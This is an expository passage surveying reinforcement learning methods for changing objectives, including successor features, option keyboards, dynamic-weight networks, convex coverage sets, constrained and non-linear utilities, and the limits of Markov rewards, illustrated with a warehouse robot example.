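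In *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates*, Alver and Precup (2021) propose storing one policy for each feature, trained to collect that feature and avoid all the others. With two kinds of item, red and green, one policy collects red and avoids green, and the other does the opposite. Earlier policy libraries usually contained policies that collected one kind and ignored the other. A policy that ignores green items picks up some on its way to red ones, so if green becomes harmful, every policy in the library may collect some of it.

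Alver and Precup compared the libraries on 17 tasks in a grid like the one with coffee and food. Their two policies did well on all the tasks. The older kind of library did badly when one item was desirable and the other harmful. Q-learning eventually overtook GPI on the same kind of task in the 2020 experiment. Expanding Alver and Precup's pair by up to three policies made no difference. Three other methods for building diverse libraries failed to cover all the tasks consistently. One, DIAYN, trains policies to visit distinguishable states, and another repeatedly adds a policy for the reward on which the current library does worst.

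Alver and Precup also prove that with n features, n such policies are enough for GPI to collect the highest possible total reward under any weights. With two features, two policies are enough, while the distance bound would require 63 for its guarantee. But Alver and Precup don't account for how long the agent takes, and they assume that moves have no random outcomes, that each feature is either zero or a fixed positive amount, and that the agent can collect each feature without affecting the others. The last assumption fails in the warehouse, because the robot cannot deliver a parcel without using energy.

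In another test, the weights changed every 500,000 steps and the agent had to infer them. Alver and Precup's library adapted better than the older one. A deep Q-network that relearned each task sometimes failed badly on a task it had trained on before.

A library can also become too large to store as separate networks. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) describes *universal successor feature approximators*, which Borsa and colleagues introduced in 2018. These use one network for the whole library and take a description of the policy as an extra input.

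### The option keyboard

GPI normally uses the task's weights in every state. An agent can earn more reward from the same library by changing the weights from state to state. Suppose the robot has stored only its original policy, and energy no longer counts. With weights (1, 0, 0) throughout, it goes short and earns 7, as before. If it instead uses the old weights (1, 1, 0) at junction 1 and (1, 0, 0) at junction 2, it goes long, then drives fast, and earns 9.

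*The Option Keyboard* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2021) extends this idea to *options*, skills that last for several moves. Each basic skill is like a piano key and has its own cumulant. A learner called the player makes a chord by choosing a weight for every key. GPI then controls the agent until it selects a special action that ends the skill, and the player chooses another chord. Forming new chords requires no further learning, but the player has to learn which chords suit the task. The task's reward no longer has to be a weighted sum of the cumulants.

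In one experiment, an agent in a grid had to keep two nutrients within set limits by eating three types of food. The agent could seek, avoid or ignore each nutrient, which gave eight useful chords from two basic skills. Barreto and colleagues compared this agent with one that had only the two basic skills and one that had no skills. The agent with the keyboard did well in both settings tested, but which of the other two did better depended heavily on the limits.

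In the other experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a target, which then moved. The robot learned to walk in three directions, 120 degrees apart, and combined these skills to walk in others. Players with chords for more directions took longer to learn but performed better in the end. The robot with the keyboard learned much faster than one that controlled its joints directly, even counting the time spent learning the three skills.

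Barreto and colleagues then replaced GPI with *additive value composition*, which evaluates each skill under its own policy and adds up the weighted values. The same kind of sum overestimated the warehouse robot's return at an impossible 8 points. On the four-legged robot, additive value composition did worse than GPI, including in a version of the test designed to suit it.

The keyboard still needs a set of skills to serve as its keys. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) notes that earlier keyboards used handmade skills, and replaces them with *eigenoptions*, which an agent discovers from its own predictions of which states it will visit.

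Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, present an algorithm for choosing the keys. If every step of the algorithm is exact, the resulting agent can act optimally for any weighted sum of the features without further learning. The algorithm starts with one policy, usually for equal weights, and trains a player that takes the task's weights as input. It then looks for weights for which no chords could produce the best behaviour. If it finds any, it learns a policy for one of those tasks, adds it to the library, removes policies that are no longer needed, and trains the player again. It repeats this search until it finds no such weights.

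The keyboard needs no more policies than a library that stores a best policy for every set of weights, and Alegre and colleagues found that it can need far fewer. It also outperformed GPI-based methods in their experiments, and its advantage grew with the number of features. But it requires training the player, which has to learn when to switch between chords for every task it may face.

### When other agents change too

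The GPI theorem assumes that only the reward changes. Other agents are part of the environment, so this assumption fails if they change their behaviour. Suppose two warehouse robots share the long route, and each robot's energy predictions are accurate only if the other is usually elsewhere. If new weights make the long route attractive to both, the robots may block each other, and both sets of predictions will be wrong even though each robot applied GPI correctly. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* therefore gives each agent's network an extra input describing its teammates' situation, so that its successor features stay valid when the teammates' objectives change. *Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games* (2025) extends successor features to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so an agent's predictions must account for an opponent trying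 to minimise its return.

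## How does a learner follow priorities that keep changing?

Sensors on a farm can save power by using weak radio links, even if a few readings get lost. During a frost alert, reliable delivery matters more than saving power. *Dynamic and Distributed Routing in IoT Networks based on Multi-Objective Q-Learning* (2025) gives this example and argues that such networks need to adjust to new priorities in real time, without retraining. An agent with a library of policies can do this if it had time to learn the right policies beforehand. Otherwise, it has to learn while its priorities are changing.

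Multi-objective reinforcement learning describes these tasks with a *vector reward*, a list with one number for each objective. For example, the warehouse robot's long, careful trip earns (6, −1, −4). *Scalarisation* turns such a list into a single number so that the agent can compare plans. *Linear* scalarisation, which the robot's designers have been using, multiplies each entry by its weight and adds the results. The weights are usually at least 0 and add up to 1, so the robot's weights (1, 1, 0) would become (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has the same best plan.

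### Restarting from a stored policy

*Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Natarajan and Tadepalli, 2005) introduced the problem of learning while the weights change, now known as the *dynamic weights* setting. Natarajan and Tadepalli suggested that a few policies might work well across the infinitely many possible sets of weights. When the weights change, their agent stores its current policy and that policy's expected return on each objective. It then calculates each stored policy's expected return under the new weights and continues learning from a copy of the best one.

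The agent compares returns because the policy with the nearest old weights may not have the highest return. Suppose the robot learned to drive carefully when energy had a weight of 0.8 and fast when it had a weight of 0.3, with parcels always at 1 and floor damage at 0. If energy's weight becomes 0.6, the nearest old weight is 0.8, but careful driving now has a return of 5.4 and fast driving has a return of 6, so the robot should start from the fast policy.

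Natarajan and Tadepalli found that a few policies covered the weights well in two small problems: network routing and a version of Buridan's ass, the donkey that cannot decide between two piles of food. Their agent stored its values in tables, which is impractical when its input comes from a camera.

### One network for all weights

*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2019) replaced the stored policies with a single neural network, called a *conditioned network*. This network takes the state and the weights w as input and estimates one value per objective for each action. The agent multiplies each value by its objective's weight and takes the action with the highest total. Similar weights often call for similar behaviour, so what the network learns for one set of weights can help with others.

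After a move with vector reward r, the target for the network's estimate is

r + γQ(s′, a′; w)

where a′ is the action with the highest weighted total in the next state s′. This is the drQ update with the weights as an extra input. The record of a move does not depend on the weights, so the agent can use the same record to learn about several sets of them. Abels and colleagues train on each record twice, once with the current weights and once with a random set from the past. The first helps the agent adapt quickly, and the second keeps it from forgetting how to behave when old priorities return.

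The agent also needs varied records, since months of careful driving would leave the warehouse robot few recent fast trips to learn from. *Diverse experience replay* therefore adds a second store of records. When the ordinary store is full, the agent moves its oldest run to the second store if that makes the returns there more varied, and otherwise deletes it. The agent keeps or deletes whole runs because, if a run's reward comes only at the end, a missing move in the middle could prevent it from learning how earlier moves led to the reward.

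### Minecart

Abels and colleagues designed a game called Minecart to test these ideas. The agent sees an image of a cart, a base and five mines containing two kinds of ore. It drives to a mine, digs up a random amount of ore and sells it at the base. The three objectives are the amount of each ore sold and the fuel used, and the weights act as prices. Seven policies are each optimal at some prices, including one that stays at the base when fuel costs too much.

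In one test, the prices changed abruptly every 50,000 steps. In the other, they moved gradually to a new random target over ten episodes, then began moving to another. The table shows the average regret per episode over all of training, so lower is better. The *separate networks* method is a deep-learning version of Natarajan and Tadepalli's approach, and the *universal approximator* takes the weights as an input but predicts only the total.

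| Learner | Rare changes, ordinary replay | Rare changes, diverse replay | Frequent changes, ordinary replay | Frequent changes, diverse replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without weights as input | 0.324 | 0.285 | 0.398 | 0.430 |
| Separate networks | 0.255 | 0.191 | 0.718 | 0.746 |
| Universal approximator | 0.338 | 0.308 | 0.435 | 0.430 |
| Conditioned network | 0.253 | 0.180 | 0.222 | 0.219 |
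| Conditioned network, trained only on current weights | 0.347 | 0.210 | 0.221 | 0.240 |

When priorities changed rarely, the baseline had to relearn after each change. Diverse replay helped every method, and by the last 250,000 steps the separate networks did about as well as the conditioned network, which had reached that level faster.

When changes were frequent, by contrast, the separate networks never had time to learn accurate values, so the agent kept old networks whose value estimates were too high and discarded better new ones. The baseline settled on a single policy for all prices. The conditioned network came close to the best possible return, with an average regret of less than 0.07 over the last 250,000 steps. Diverse replay made little difference to it, because the frequent changes kept its recent experience varied. Training on past weights also mattered less, since the network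 had no time to specialise in the current ones.

The network continued to train throughout both tests, so the results show how well it adapts with some further learning, not how well a finished network handles weights it was not trained on. In *Dynamic Preference Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Internet Network Management*, Heo and colleagues (2025) also found that agents trained with varying weights generalised to various preferences significantly better than agents trained with fixed weights.

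### Two policies for every choice of weights

To see how many policies an agent needs, take the warehouse robot with floor damage ignored, and let p be the weight on parcels and e the weight on energy.

| Plan | Total |
|---|---|
| Short | 7p − 4e |
| Long, then careful | 6p − e |
| Long, then fast | 9p − 5e |

Careful driving beats fast driving when e is more than 0.75 times p, and fast driving is better when e is below that. The short plan is never best, because it beats careful driving only if e is less than a third of p, and beats fast driving only if e is more than twice p. The careful and fast policies are therefore enough to cover every choice of weights.

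A *convex coverage set* contains a best policy for every choice of linear weights. It can leave out reasonable compromises such as the short plan, which delivers more parcels than careful driving and uses less energy than fast driving. The short plan is on the *Pareto front*, the set of plans for which no other plan is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. It would be the right choice under some non-linear rules, such as using as little energy as possible while delivering at least seven parcels.

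Linear weights can also cause sudden jumps in behaviour. As e falls below 0.75p, the robot's energy use jumps from 1 unit to 5. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) proves that under one non-linear rule and some mild conditions, the best returns change smoothly with the preferences.

### Optimistic linear support

The robot has only three plans to compare, but in a larger task the agent has to find a convex coverage set without trying every set of weights. The *optimistic linear support* algorithm does this by choosing which weights to train on next.

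The algorithm starts with the extremes, so the robot learns the fast plan with all the weight on parcels and the careful plan with all of it on energy. The algorithm then looks for *corner weights*, where the best stored policy changes from one to another. Here they are 4/7 for parcels and 3/7 for energy, and both plans are worth 3.

Next, the algorithm estimates how much a new policy could gain at the corner weights. The robot has already found that no plan can deliver more than 9 parcels or use less than 1 unit of energy, so no plan can be worth more than 4/7 × 9 − 3/7 × 1, or about 4.7. This bound is optimistic because no plan achieves both limits at once, but it shows that a new policy could improve on the current best value of 3 by at most 1.7. If there were several corners, the algorithm would start with the one that has the largest possible gain. The warehouse has only one, and training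 there produces nothing worth more than 3, so the set of policies is complete after three rounds of training.

Checking the extremes and corners is enough because each policy's value changes in a straight line as the weights change. Between neighbouring corners, a single stored policy is the best one available, so the best stored value follows one line. The best possible value is the maximum of many such lines, so its graph can only bend upwards. The gap between the best possible value and the best stored value is therefore largest at one of the ends.

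*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) combines this algorithm with successor features. Its method, SFOLS, learns the successor features of each policy it finds and uses GPI to choose actions. Once the convex coverage set is complete, it contains an optimal policy for any weights, and GPI does at least as well as every stored policy. The agent can therefore act optimally on any new weights without further learning.

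The guarantee assumes that:

- the reward is always a weighted sum of features that the agent can observe,
- the environment stays the same, and
- the agent finds an optimal policy for each set of weights it trains on.

If the stored policies are only within ε of optimal, then for any set of weights, the best of them is within ε of optimal. Unlike Alver and Precup's theorem, this result allows random outcomes. Alegre and colleagues also assume that no weight is negative. If designers might later penalise something they now reward, they can include that feature a second time with the opposite sign.

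GPI is most useful before the convex coverage set is complete. In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine game that trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it, GPI could reproduce every policy in the set after SFOLS had learned only three policies. SFOLS also solved a task with a simulated robot arm and four targets after five rounds of training, while competing methods had not matched it after three times as many.

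In a version of the four rooms, it did worse for the first five rounds than a method that repeatedly trains on the worst-case reward, but that method then stopped improving. Alver and Precup's library did poorly, and Alegre and colleagues suspect this is because its guarantee covers only undiscounted rewards.

In the final test, the robot arm's weights changed every 10,000 steps. SFOLS always did about as well as the other methods or better, while a deep Q-network struggled to readapt. However, SFOLS had already finished 15 rounds of training before the test began. Abels and colleagues point out that when weights change over time, there is often no time for such preparation, and that it involves training for weights that may never come up.

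A complete set also goes out of date if the environment changes, for example when a new shelf blocks the long route. Abdelfattah, Kasmarik and Hu (2023) address this in *A Robust Policy Bootstrapping Algorithm for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* with an algorithm that keeps revising its convex coverage set as the agent works.

### When the number of objectives grows

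Suppose a robot's task has weights for parcels and energy, and the designers then add floor damage. A conditioned network with two inputs for weights cannot take a third. Li and colleagues solve this with a recurrent network that reads the weights one at a time and summarises them in a fixed-length list. The rest of the agent's network then receives the same number of inputs however many objectives there are.

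Adding an objective may also enlarge the convex coverage set. With weights of 1 for parcels, 3 for energy and 3 for floor damage, the short plan scores −5, fast driving −6 and careful driving −9. The short plan was never best with two objectives, but now it belongs in the set. The number of possible weightings grows too. If each weight is a multiple of 0.1 and the weights add up to 1, there are 11 combinations for two objectives, 66 for three, 1,001 for five and more than three million for sixteen.

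Old records cause a different problem because they contain no entry for floor damage, and a diverse replay store that compared runs by parcels and energy may have deleted the few runs that would have been informative about it. Li and colleagues clear the store at the start of each task. Their agent keeps a *reward model*, a network that predicts the reward for every objective so far, so it can practise old objectives on new experience even if their reward signals have disappeared. If the predictions are never wrong by more than δ, the best policy for the predicted rewards collects at most 2δ/(1 − γ) less total discounted reward than the best policy for the true ones. With a discount γ of 0.99 and errors of up to 0.01, the loss is at most 2.

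The agent was tested on sequences of five tasks, each with two objectives from a pool of five or six. The table shows its *hypervolume*, which measures the range of outcomes that an agent's results match or beat on every objective. Scores are relative to an agent that trained only on the current objectives. CLEAR is an existing method that replays records from all earlier tasks.

| Method | Fruit tree | Grid | Four-legged robot | One-legged robot |
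|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current objectives only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CLEAR | 0.85 | 4.21 | 1.78 | 2.03 |
| Reward model | 1.06 | 4.54 | 1.89 | 8.23 |

Li and colleagues report an average advantage of 171 percentage points over CLEAR, but about 90% of it comes from the one-legged robot. The differences on the grid and the four-legged robot were smaller than the variation between runs. The reward model also can't help with a completely new objective until the agent has observed some rewards for it.

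Park and Sung (2025) write in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that most multi-objective methods have been developed for two to four objectives. Their method compresses the reward vector into a shorter one as the agent learns, while preserving Pareto-optimality. It significantly outperformed other ways of compressing rewards during learning, including in an environment with sixteen objectives.

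### Do agents follow their weights?

An agent can produce a good range of results and still respond badly to its weights. If the warehouse robot mixed up its two policies, driving carefully when parcels matter most and fast when energy does, its hypervolume would be the same as if it had chosen correctly. Its *expected utility*, another common measure, would also be the same, because it pairs each set of weights with the best result the agent produced under any weights. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), a study of humanoid robots that users steer by changing the weights, reports both measures.

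de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, tested how serious this problem is. They trained a version of PPO with the weights as an input on Tetris, Snake and a team battle game, and compared it with two agents that ignored the weights entirely. In Snake and the battle game, ordinary PPO had a higher hypervolume and expected utility than the agent that could respond to its weights.

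One proposed measure is the rank correlation between each objective's weight and its return. It is 1 if a higher weight always brings a higher return, and 0 if the two are unrelated. In Tetris, it was between 0.70 and 0.87 for all three objectives. In the battle game, it was 0.74 for gaining experience but only 0.06 for towers. In Snake, it was 0.96 for the objective about dying and −0.66 for one about corpses, so giving the corpse objective more weight tended to lower its return.

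A low correlation does not necessarily mean that the agent learned poorly, because some objectives may hardly conflict with the others. A strongly negative correlation is stronger evidence of poor learning, because the best policy's return on an objective never falls when that objective's weight rises and the other weights stay in proportion to one another. These results also come from the best of 30 training runs for each game, so they may not be typical.

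De las Heras Molins and colleagues also changed the weights halfway through a game of Tetris. At first, only combos and fast drops counted, and then only rotations did. Without further training, the agent began to rotate pieces much more often after a short delay, which came from the network's memory of recent moves.

*GraphAllocBench* (2026) found similar problems in tests with more objectives. It compared four methods that take preferences as input on resource allocation problems. On three problems with five objectives, one method, Pareto Set Learning, covered a wide range of outcomes, but only 9% to 22% of its solutions were non-dominated. On another problem, Pareto Set Learning had the highest hypervolume, but a PPO agent followed the preferences better.

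### Weights that the agent has to predict or infer

A conditioned network's targets use the same weights for every later move, so the agent plans as if its current priorities will last. This can be a mistake when the priorities are about to change. For example, if saving energy will matter more in an hour, a robot should make its long trips now. *Robust Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Preferences* models how preferences change and includes them in the state, so an agent can plan for the change.

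In *Learning What Matters Now*, the weights drift with the situation and the agent cannot observe them. It estimates how likely different weights are, updates the estimate from recent experience, and passes it to a policy that takes weights as an input. If the estimate is wrong, the agent will pursue the wrong priorities even if it follows its weights perfectly.

Designers may also know what they want without being able to write a reward for it. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) have a teacher compare pairs of short recordings of behaviour under given weights. From these comparisons, the agent learns a reward for each objective, and then a policy that takes the weights as an input. The agent searches the plans it has learned for all weights, so a plan found under one set of priorities can immediately improve its estimates for another. This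 did about as well as learning from the true rewards on standard tests, and better on an energy management task and a simulated highway. Such comparisons could help the warehouse designers if they can recognise a badly scratched floor but have no sensor to measure the damage.

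## Which goals cannot be written as a weighted sum?

The warehouse robot's short route delivers 7 parcels and uses 4 units of energy. The robot's designers might well want this compromise. But if floor damage does not count, no positive weights will make the robot choose it, because either careful or fast driving always scores higher.

A limit can express goals that a weighted sum can't. If the robot may use at most 4 units of energy in any run, it can't drive fast, and the short route delivers the most parcels of the remaining options.

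### In every run, or on average?

If the limit applies only to the average over many runs, the robot can drive fast on three runs out of four and carefully on the other. On average, it then uses 4 units and delivers 8.25 parcels per run, which is more parcels than the short route delivers.

The difference is in when the designers apply their *utility function*, the rule u that turns a list of returns into one number. For the *scalarised expected return*, they average the returns over many runs and then apply u. For the *expected scalarised return*, they apply u to each run and then average the results. Suppose a result is worth its number of parcels if it uses at most 4 units of energy, and nothing otherwise.

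| Plan | Scalarised expected return | Expected scalarised return |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 7 | **7** |
| Long, then careful | 6 | 6 |
| Long, then fast | 0 | 0 |
| Fast on three runs in four, otherwise careful | **8.25** | 1.5 |

With a weighted sum, scoring the average outcome gives the same result as scoring each outcome and averaging the scores. Hayes and colleagues use a commuter to show how the two can differ for other goals. If the employer is flexible, early arrivals make up for late ones, so the average matters. If the employer fines the commuter for every late arrival, each journey matters separately.

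The criterion also affects which policies an agent should store. If only averages matter and the agent may choose between policies at random, a convex coverage set is enough for any utility function that rises when an objective improves. The robot could meet an average limit of 3 units by driving fast half the time. If every run has to meet the limit, the robot needs the short plan too. Choosing at random can also be unacceptable in itself. Hayes and colleagues note that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine, and that a reservoir controller choosing at random might occasionally open the gates and flood a town.

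### Thresholds and rankings

Designers can replace weights with other rules. With *thresholds*, the agent tries to reach a set level on as many objectives as possible and gets no credit for exceeding it. A *lexicographic* order ranks the objectives, and each one counts only if plans tie on everything ranked above it. If floor damage ranks first and parcels second, the short and fast plans tie on damage, and the robot chooses the fast plan because it delivers more parcels.

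*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) derives lexicographic orders from the theory of rational choice. That theory usually assumes *continuity*, which means that if plan B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. But if C is a disaster so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs any gain, no lottery with a chance of C is as good as B, and a single number cannot represent the preferences. Two numbers can represent them if the agent first compares the probability of avoiding the disaster, then uses expected reward to break ties.

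Shakerinava and colleagues compare the rules on a journey with a shortcut through an unsafe area. An agent penalised for time spent there may still take the shortcut, and so may an agent with a limit above zero on that time. A lexicographic agent that ranks safety first goes around. They also prove that in finite environments with discounting, a lexicographic agent always has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. An agent with limits on its averages may have to randomise, and its best policy can depend on where it starts.

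A strict ranking is inflexible, though. No number of parcels could justify the slightest extra damage, and parcels would count only when damage is exactly tied, which is rare when values are estimates. Shakerinava and colleagues cite an algorithm that allows some slack on each objective, and acknowledge that objectives that cannot be traded off may be uncommon in practice.

Designers can often change a ranking of goals without new training. If there are finitely many plans, the best plan under any ranking is also best under some set of positive weights, so a convex coverage set contains it. The robot would drive carefully if energy came first and fast if parcels came first. Changing a threshold is harder because the best plan under the new threshold may not be best under any set of weights, as with the short route.

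### Multipliers that adjust themselves

To meet a limit on an average, an agent can use a *multiplier*, a weight that rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. Suppose the robot may use 4 units of energy per run on average. Its multiplier for energy starts at 0, so it drives fast. Each fast run is 1 unit over the limit and, with a step size of 0.1, raises the multiplier by 0.1. After eight runs the multiplier is 0.8, and careful driving is now better. A careful run is 3 units under the limit, so the multiplier drops to 0.5 and the robot drives fast again. From then on it makes three fast runs for every careful one, the mixture that delivers 8.25 parcels.

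No fixed weight would produce this pattern. At exactly 0.75, every mixture of fast and careful driving scores the same, and at any other weight one plan is always better. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in a monitoring task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. Each step at the base earns a reward of 1. If both regions earn less than 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which is too much. If either earns more than 1, the agent goes to the more valuable region and stays there. If both earn exactly 1, all policies are equally good, including ones that never visit one of the regions.

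Their solution is to train a policy that takes the multipliers as an input, much like Abels and colleagues' conditioned network, and to keep updating the multipliers while the agent works. They prove that the agent's long-run averages then meet every limit with probability one. The expected main reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where η is the step size and B is the largest gap between any single reward and its limit. The proof assumes that:

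- the agent has learned the best policy for each setting of the multipliers,
- some policy meets every limit with room to spare, and
- the averages the agent measures are unbiased.

In a test with four regions, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in them. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs.

The limits are easy to change after training. For any given multipliers, a limit shifts every policy's score by the same amount, so it does not affect what the agent learns and matters only when the agent updates its multipliers during operation. Designers could raise a limit from 20% to 25% without retraining, as long as some policy can meet the new limits and the multipliers stay within the range that training covered.

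This method does not keep individual runs within a limit, and the robot in the example breaks its own three times out of four. To respect a limit in every run, an agent needs to track what it has used so far. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the accumulated cost to the state and reduces the reward when the agent exceeds the limit. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a stricter version by Sootla and colleagues, in which the penalty is infinite. If such an agent trained with many budgets, designers could presumably change the limit later by giving it a new one.

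### Why past rewards matter

An agent with linear weights can ignore the rewards it has already received, because they add the same amount to every option it still has. Under a non-linear rule, the value of a future reward can depend on past ones. A robot that has used 3 of its 4 units of energy should treat the next unit differently from a robot that has used none. Hayes and colleagues explain that, because of this dependence, the *Bellman equation* no longer holds. Methods such as Q-learning rely on that equation to evaluate future rewards separately from past ones.

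*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives a small example with two objectives. The agent's first move earns (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability. It then chooses between another (4, 0) and another (0, 4). Its utility is the lower of its two totals, so it should balance them. If it remembers its first reward, it chooses the opposite one and always ends with (4, 4), for a utility of 4. If its choice depends only on its current state, it chooses wrongly half the time and ends with (8, 0) or (0, 8), for a utility of 0. Its average utility is then 2, and choosing at random doesn't raise that average.

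The usual remedy is an *augmented state*, which combines the ordinary state with the discounted sum of rewards so far. Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent using one, unlike an ordinary agent with a fixed policy, needs its reward signals after deployment even if it has finished learning. Earlier work had overlooked this. The signals remain available in a video game or in online trading, but researchers often train robots using extra equipment to measure rewards, such as thermal cameras and motion capture, that is absent where the robots later work. Even if the equipment is there, it can fail, and the agent can then no longer follow its policy properly. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' agent has the same limitation because it needs rewards to update its multipliers.

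Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards. This is easier than inferring a reward from human preferences, because the agent observes true rewards during training. But a model that predicts averages can lose information the agent needs. In their example, it would predict (2, 2) for the first move, and the agent would again have to guess. The original route would then score 2 instead of the 4 it scores with true rewards, making it worse than a route that always earns (3, 3) in total, which scores 3 either way. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend that the agent train on the model's predictions from the start if true rewards will be missing after deployment.

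### What can a single reward express?

Most learning algorithms use a *Markov* reward, which depends on the current state and action but not on anything earlier. Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some tasks have no such reward. For example, suppose an agent on a grid may choose any direction but must always move in that direction. Four policies are acceptable, and no Markov reward makes all four better than every other policy.

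A smaller example shows why. An agent passes through two states and has to take a different action in each. If the two ways of doing this are both optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so repeating the same action is optimal too.

Abel and colleagues assume a finite environment, a fixed discount and deterministic policies, which they judge by expected return from the starting state. Under these assumptions, they provide an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. The algorithm requires full knowledge of the environment.

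Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study rules that rank policies by their expected returns on several objectives. They prove that if a single Markov reward produces the same ranking as such a rule, a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. Limits, thresholds, lexicographic orders and maximising the lowest return therefore have no equivalent Markov reward, except in degenerate cases such as a limit that every policy meets.

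The theorem keeps the states and the discount fixed, and it makes the demanding requirement that the reward rank *all* policies correctly. Skalse and Abate also show that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. For example, a reward of 1 for taking the short route would make the robot take it. But that reward rates careful and fast driving equally, although only careful driving respects the energy limit. Skalse and Abate require the whole ranking because agents rarely find the best policy in a complex task, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones. A handmade reward like this is also hard to change, because if the limit rose to 5 units, the designers would have to write a new one and the robot would have to learn it.

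Skalse and Abate found similar limits for two other kinds of goal. The first is risk aversion, such as preferring a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. With a discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce the standard risk-averse utility functions for every conceivable sequence of states and actions. The second kind concerns what an agent *could* do, such as "always be able to return to the start". Designers can write a reward for this goal in any one environment by working out from which states the agent can return, but no single reward expresses it in all environments.

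### Objectives with different discounts

A weighted sum can also fail when objectives differ in how much they discount the future. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that either works or plays each day. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Working forever is worth 3, while playing once and then working forever is worth 3.2. The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow, but the next day it faces the same choice and plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is worth only 1.

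Pitis proves that no Markov combination of objectives with arbitrary discounts can satisfy every condition on a short list. The main conditions are that the agent follows the usual axioms of rational choice, that its preferences about tomorrow do not change when tomorrow comes, and that it is indifferent between two plans whenever they are equally good under every objective. If all the discounts are equal, a weighted sum satisfies these conditions.

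The remedy is to multiply each objective's weight by its own discount as time passes. After the first day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Working immediately is now worth 2.70, and one more day of play followed by work is worth 2.68, so the agent starts work. The agent has to remember only one extra number per objective. However, its preferences on the first day determine its plans forever. Pitis suggests letting the old weights fade, so that the agent can follow new preferences without putting off work every day.

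### Does a richer state remove the limits?

Other goals also become ordinary rewards when the agent remembers more. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and not yet received it. This reward depends on the past but becomes Markov if the state includes unfilled orders. Similarly, an agent on a grid can earn a reward for each later move that matches its first direction if it remembers that direction. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) cites a demonstration that a simple addition to the state resolves a counterexample from Abel and colleagues. An automaton can serve as the memory for more complicated instructions.

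Designers can also keep several rewards instead of enlarging the state. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that a list of Markov rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. For instance, in the two-state task, designers could count each action separately and require one of each.

Pitis notes that if an agent stores its full history, the number of possible states can grow exponentially with the history's length, so it helps to store a short summary instead, such as the energy used so far. The agent also can't tell from its memory of the past whether it could still get back to the start.

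In the warehouse, the designers could turn the energy limit into a new reward component that is −1 whenever a run uses more than 4 units. With a weight of 1 on parcels, 0 on energy and 10 on this component, the short route scores 7, careful driving 6 and fast driving −1, so the weighted sum now selects the short route. If energy use varied from run to run, the robot's state would also have to include the energy used so far. Changing the weights could not raise the limit from 4 to 5. That would require another component, and the robot would have to learn new predictions for it.

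## Can tasks be combined with “and”, “or” and “not”?

Many instructions are either met or not, such as a limit on the energy the warehouse robot uses in a run. People join such instructions with "and", "or" and "not". For example, the robot might have to unload at a bay that has both a ramp and a cold store, or at any bay except the one under repair. Weighted sums express such instructions badly, but an agent that has learned the right kind of values can combine those values with simple arithmetic and act on the result without further learning.

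### Why adding rewards does not mean "and"

Suppose the warehouse floor is a grid, six squares wide and four high, with a loading bay in each corner. A run ends when the robot unloads at a bay. The robot loses 1 point for each move, earns 8 for unloading at a wanted bay, and earns 0 for unloading at any other bay. It has learned the task *top*, where both top bays are wanted, and the task *left*, where both left bays are wanted. The robot is on the right-hand edge, one move above the bottom-right bay and two moves below the top-right one.

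The designers want the robot to satisfy both tasks, which it can do only by delivering to the top-left bay. If they add the two rewards together, each move subtracts 2 points, the top-left bay gives 16, and the top-right and bottom-left bays give 8. The top-left bay is seven moves away, so going there earns 16 − 14 = 2 points. The top-right bay is two moves away and earns 8 − 4 = 4, so the robot unloads there and satisfies only one of the tasks. Averaging the rewards halves these figures but leads to the same choice. *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) raises this objection to earlier methods that used an average to approximate "and".

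Subtraction does not express "not" either. Reversing the sign of the left task's reward would give the robot a point for every move, so it would drive around forever.

### The Boolean task algebra

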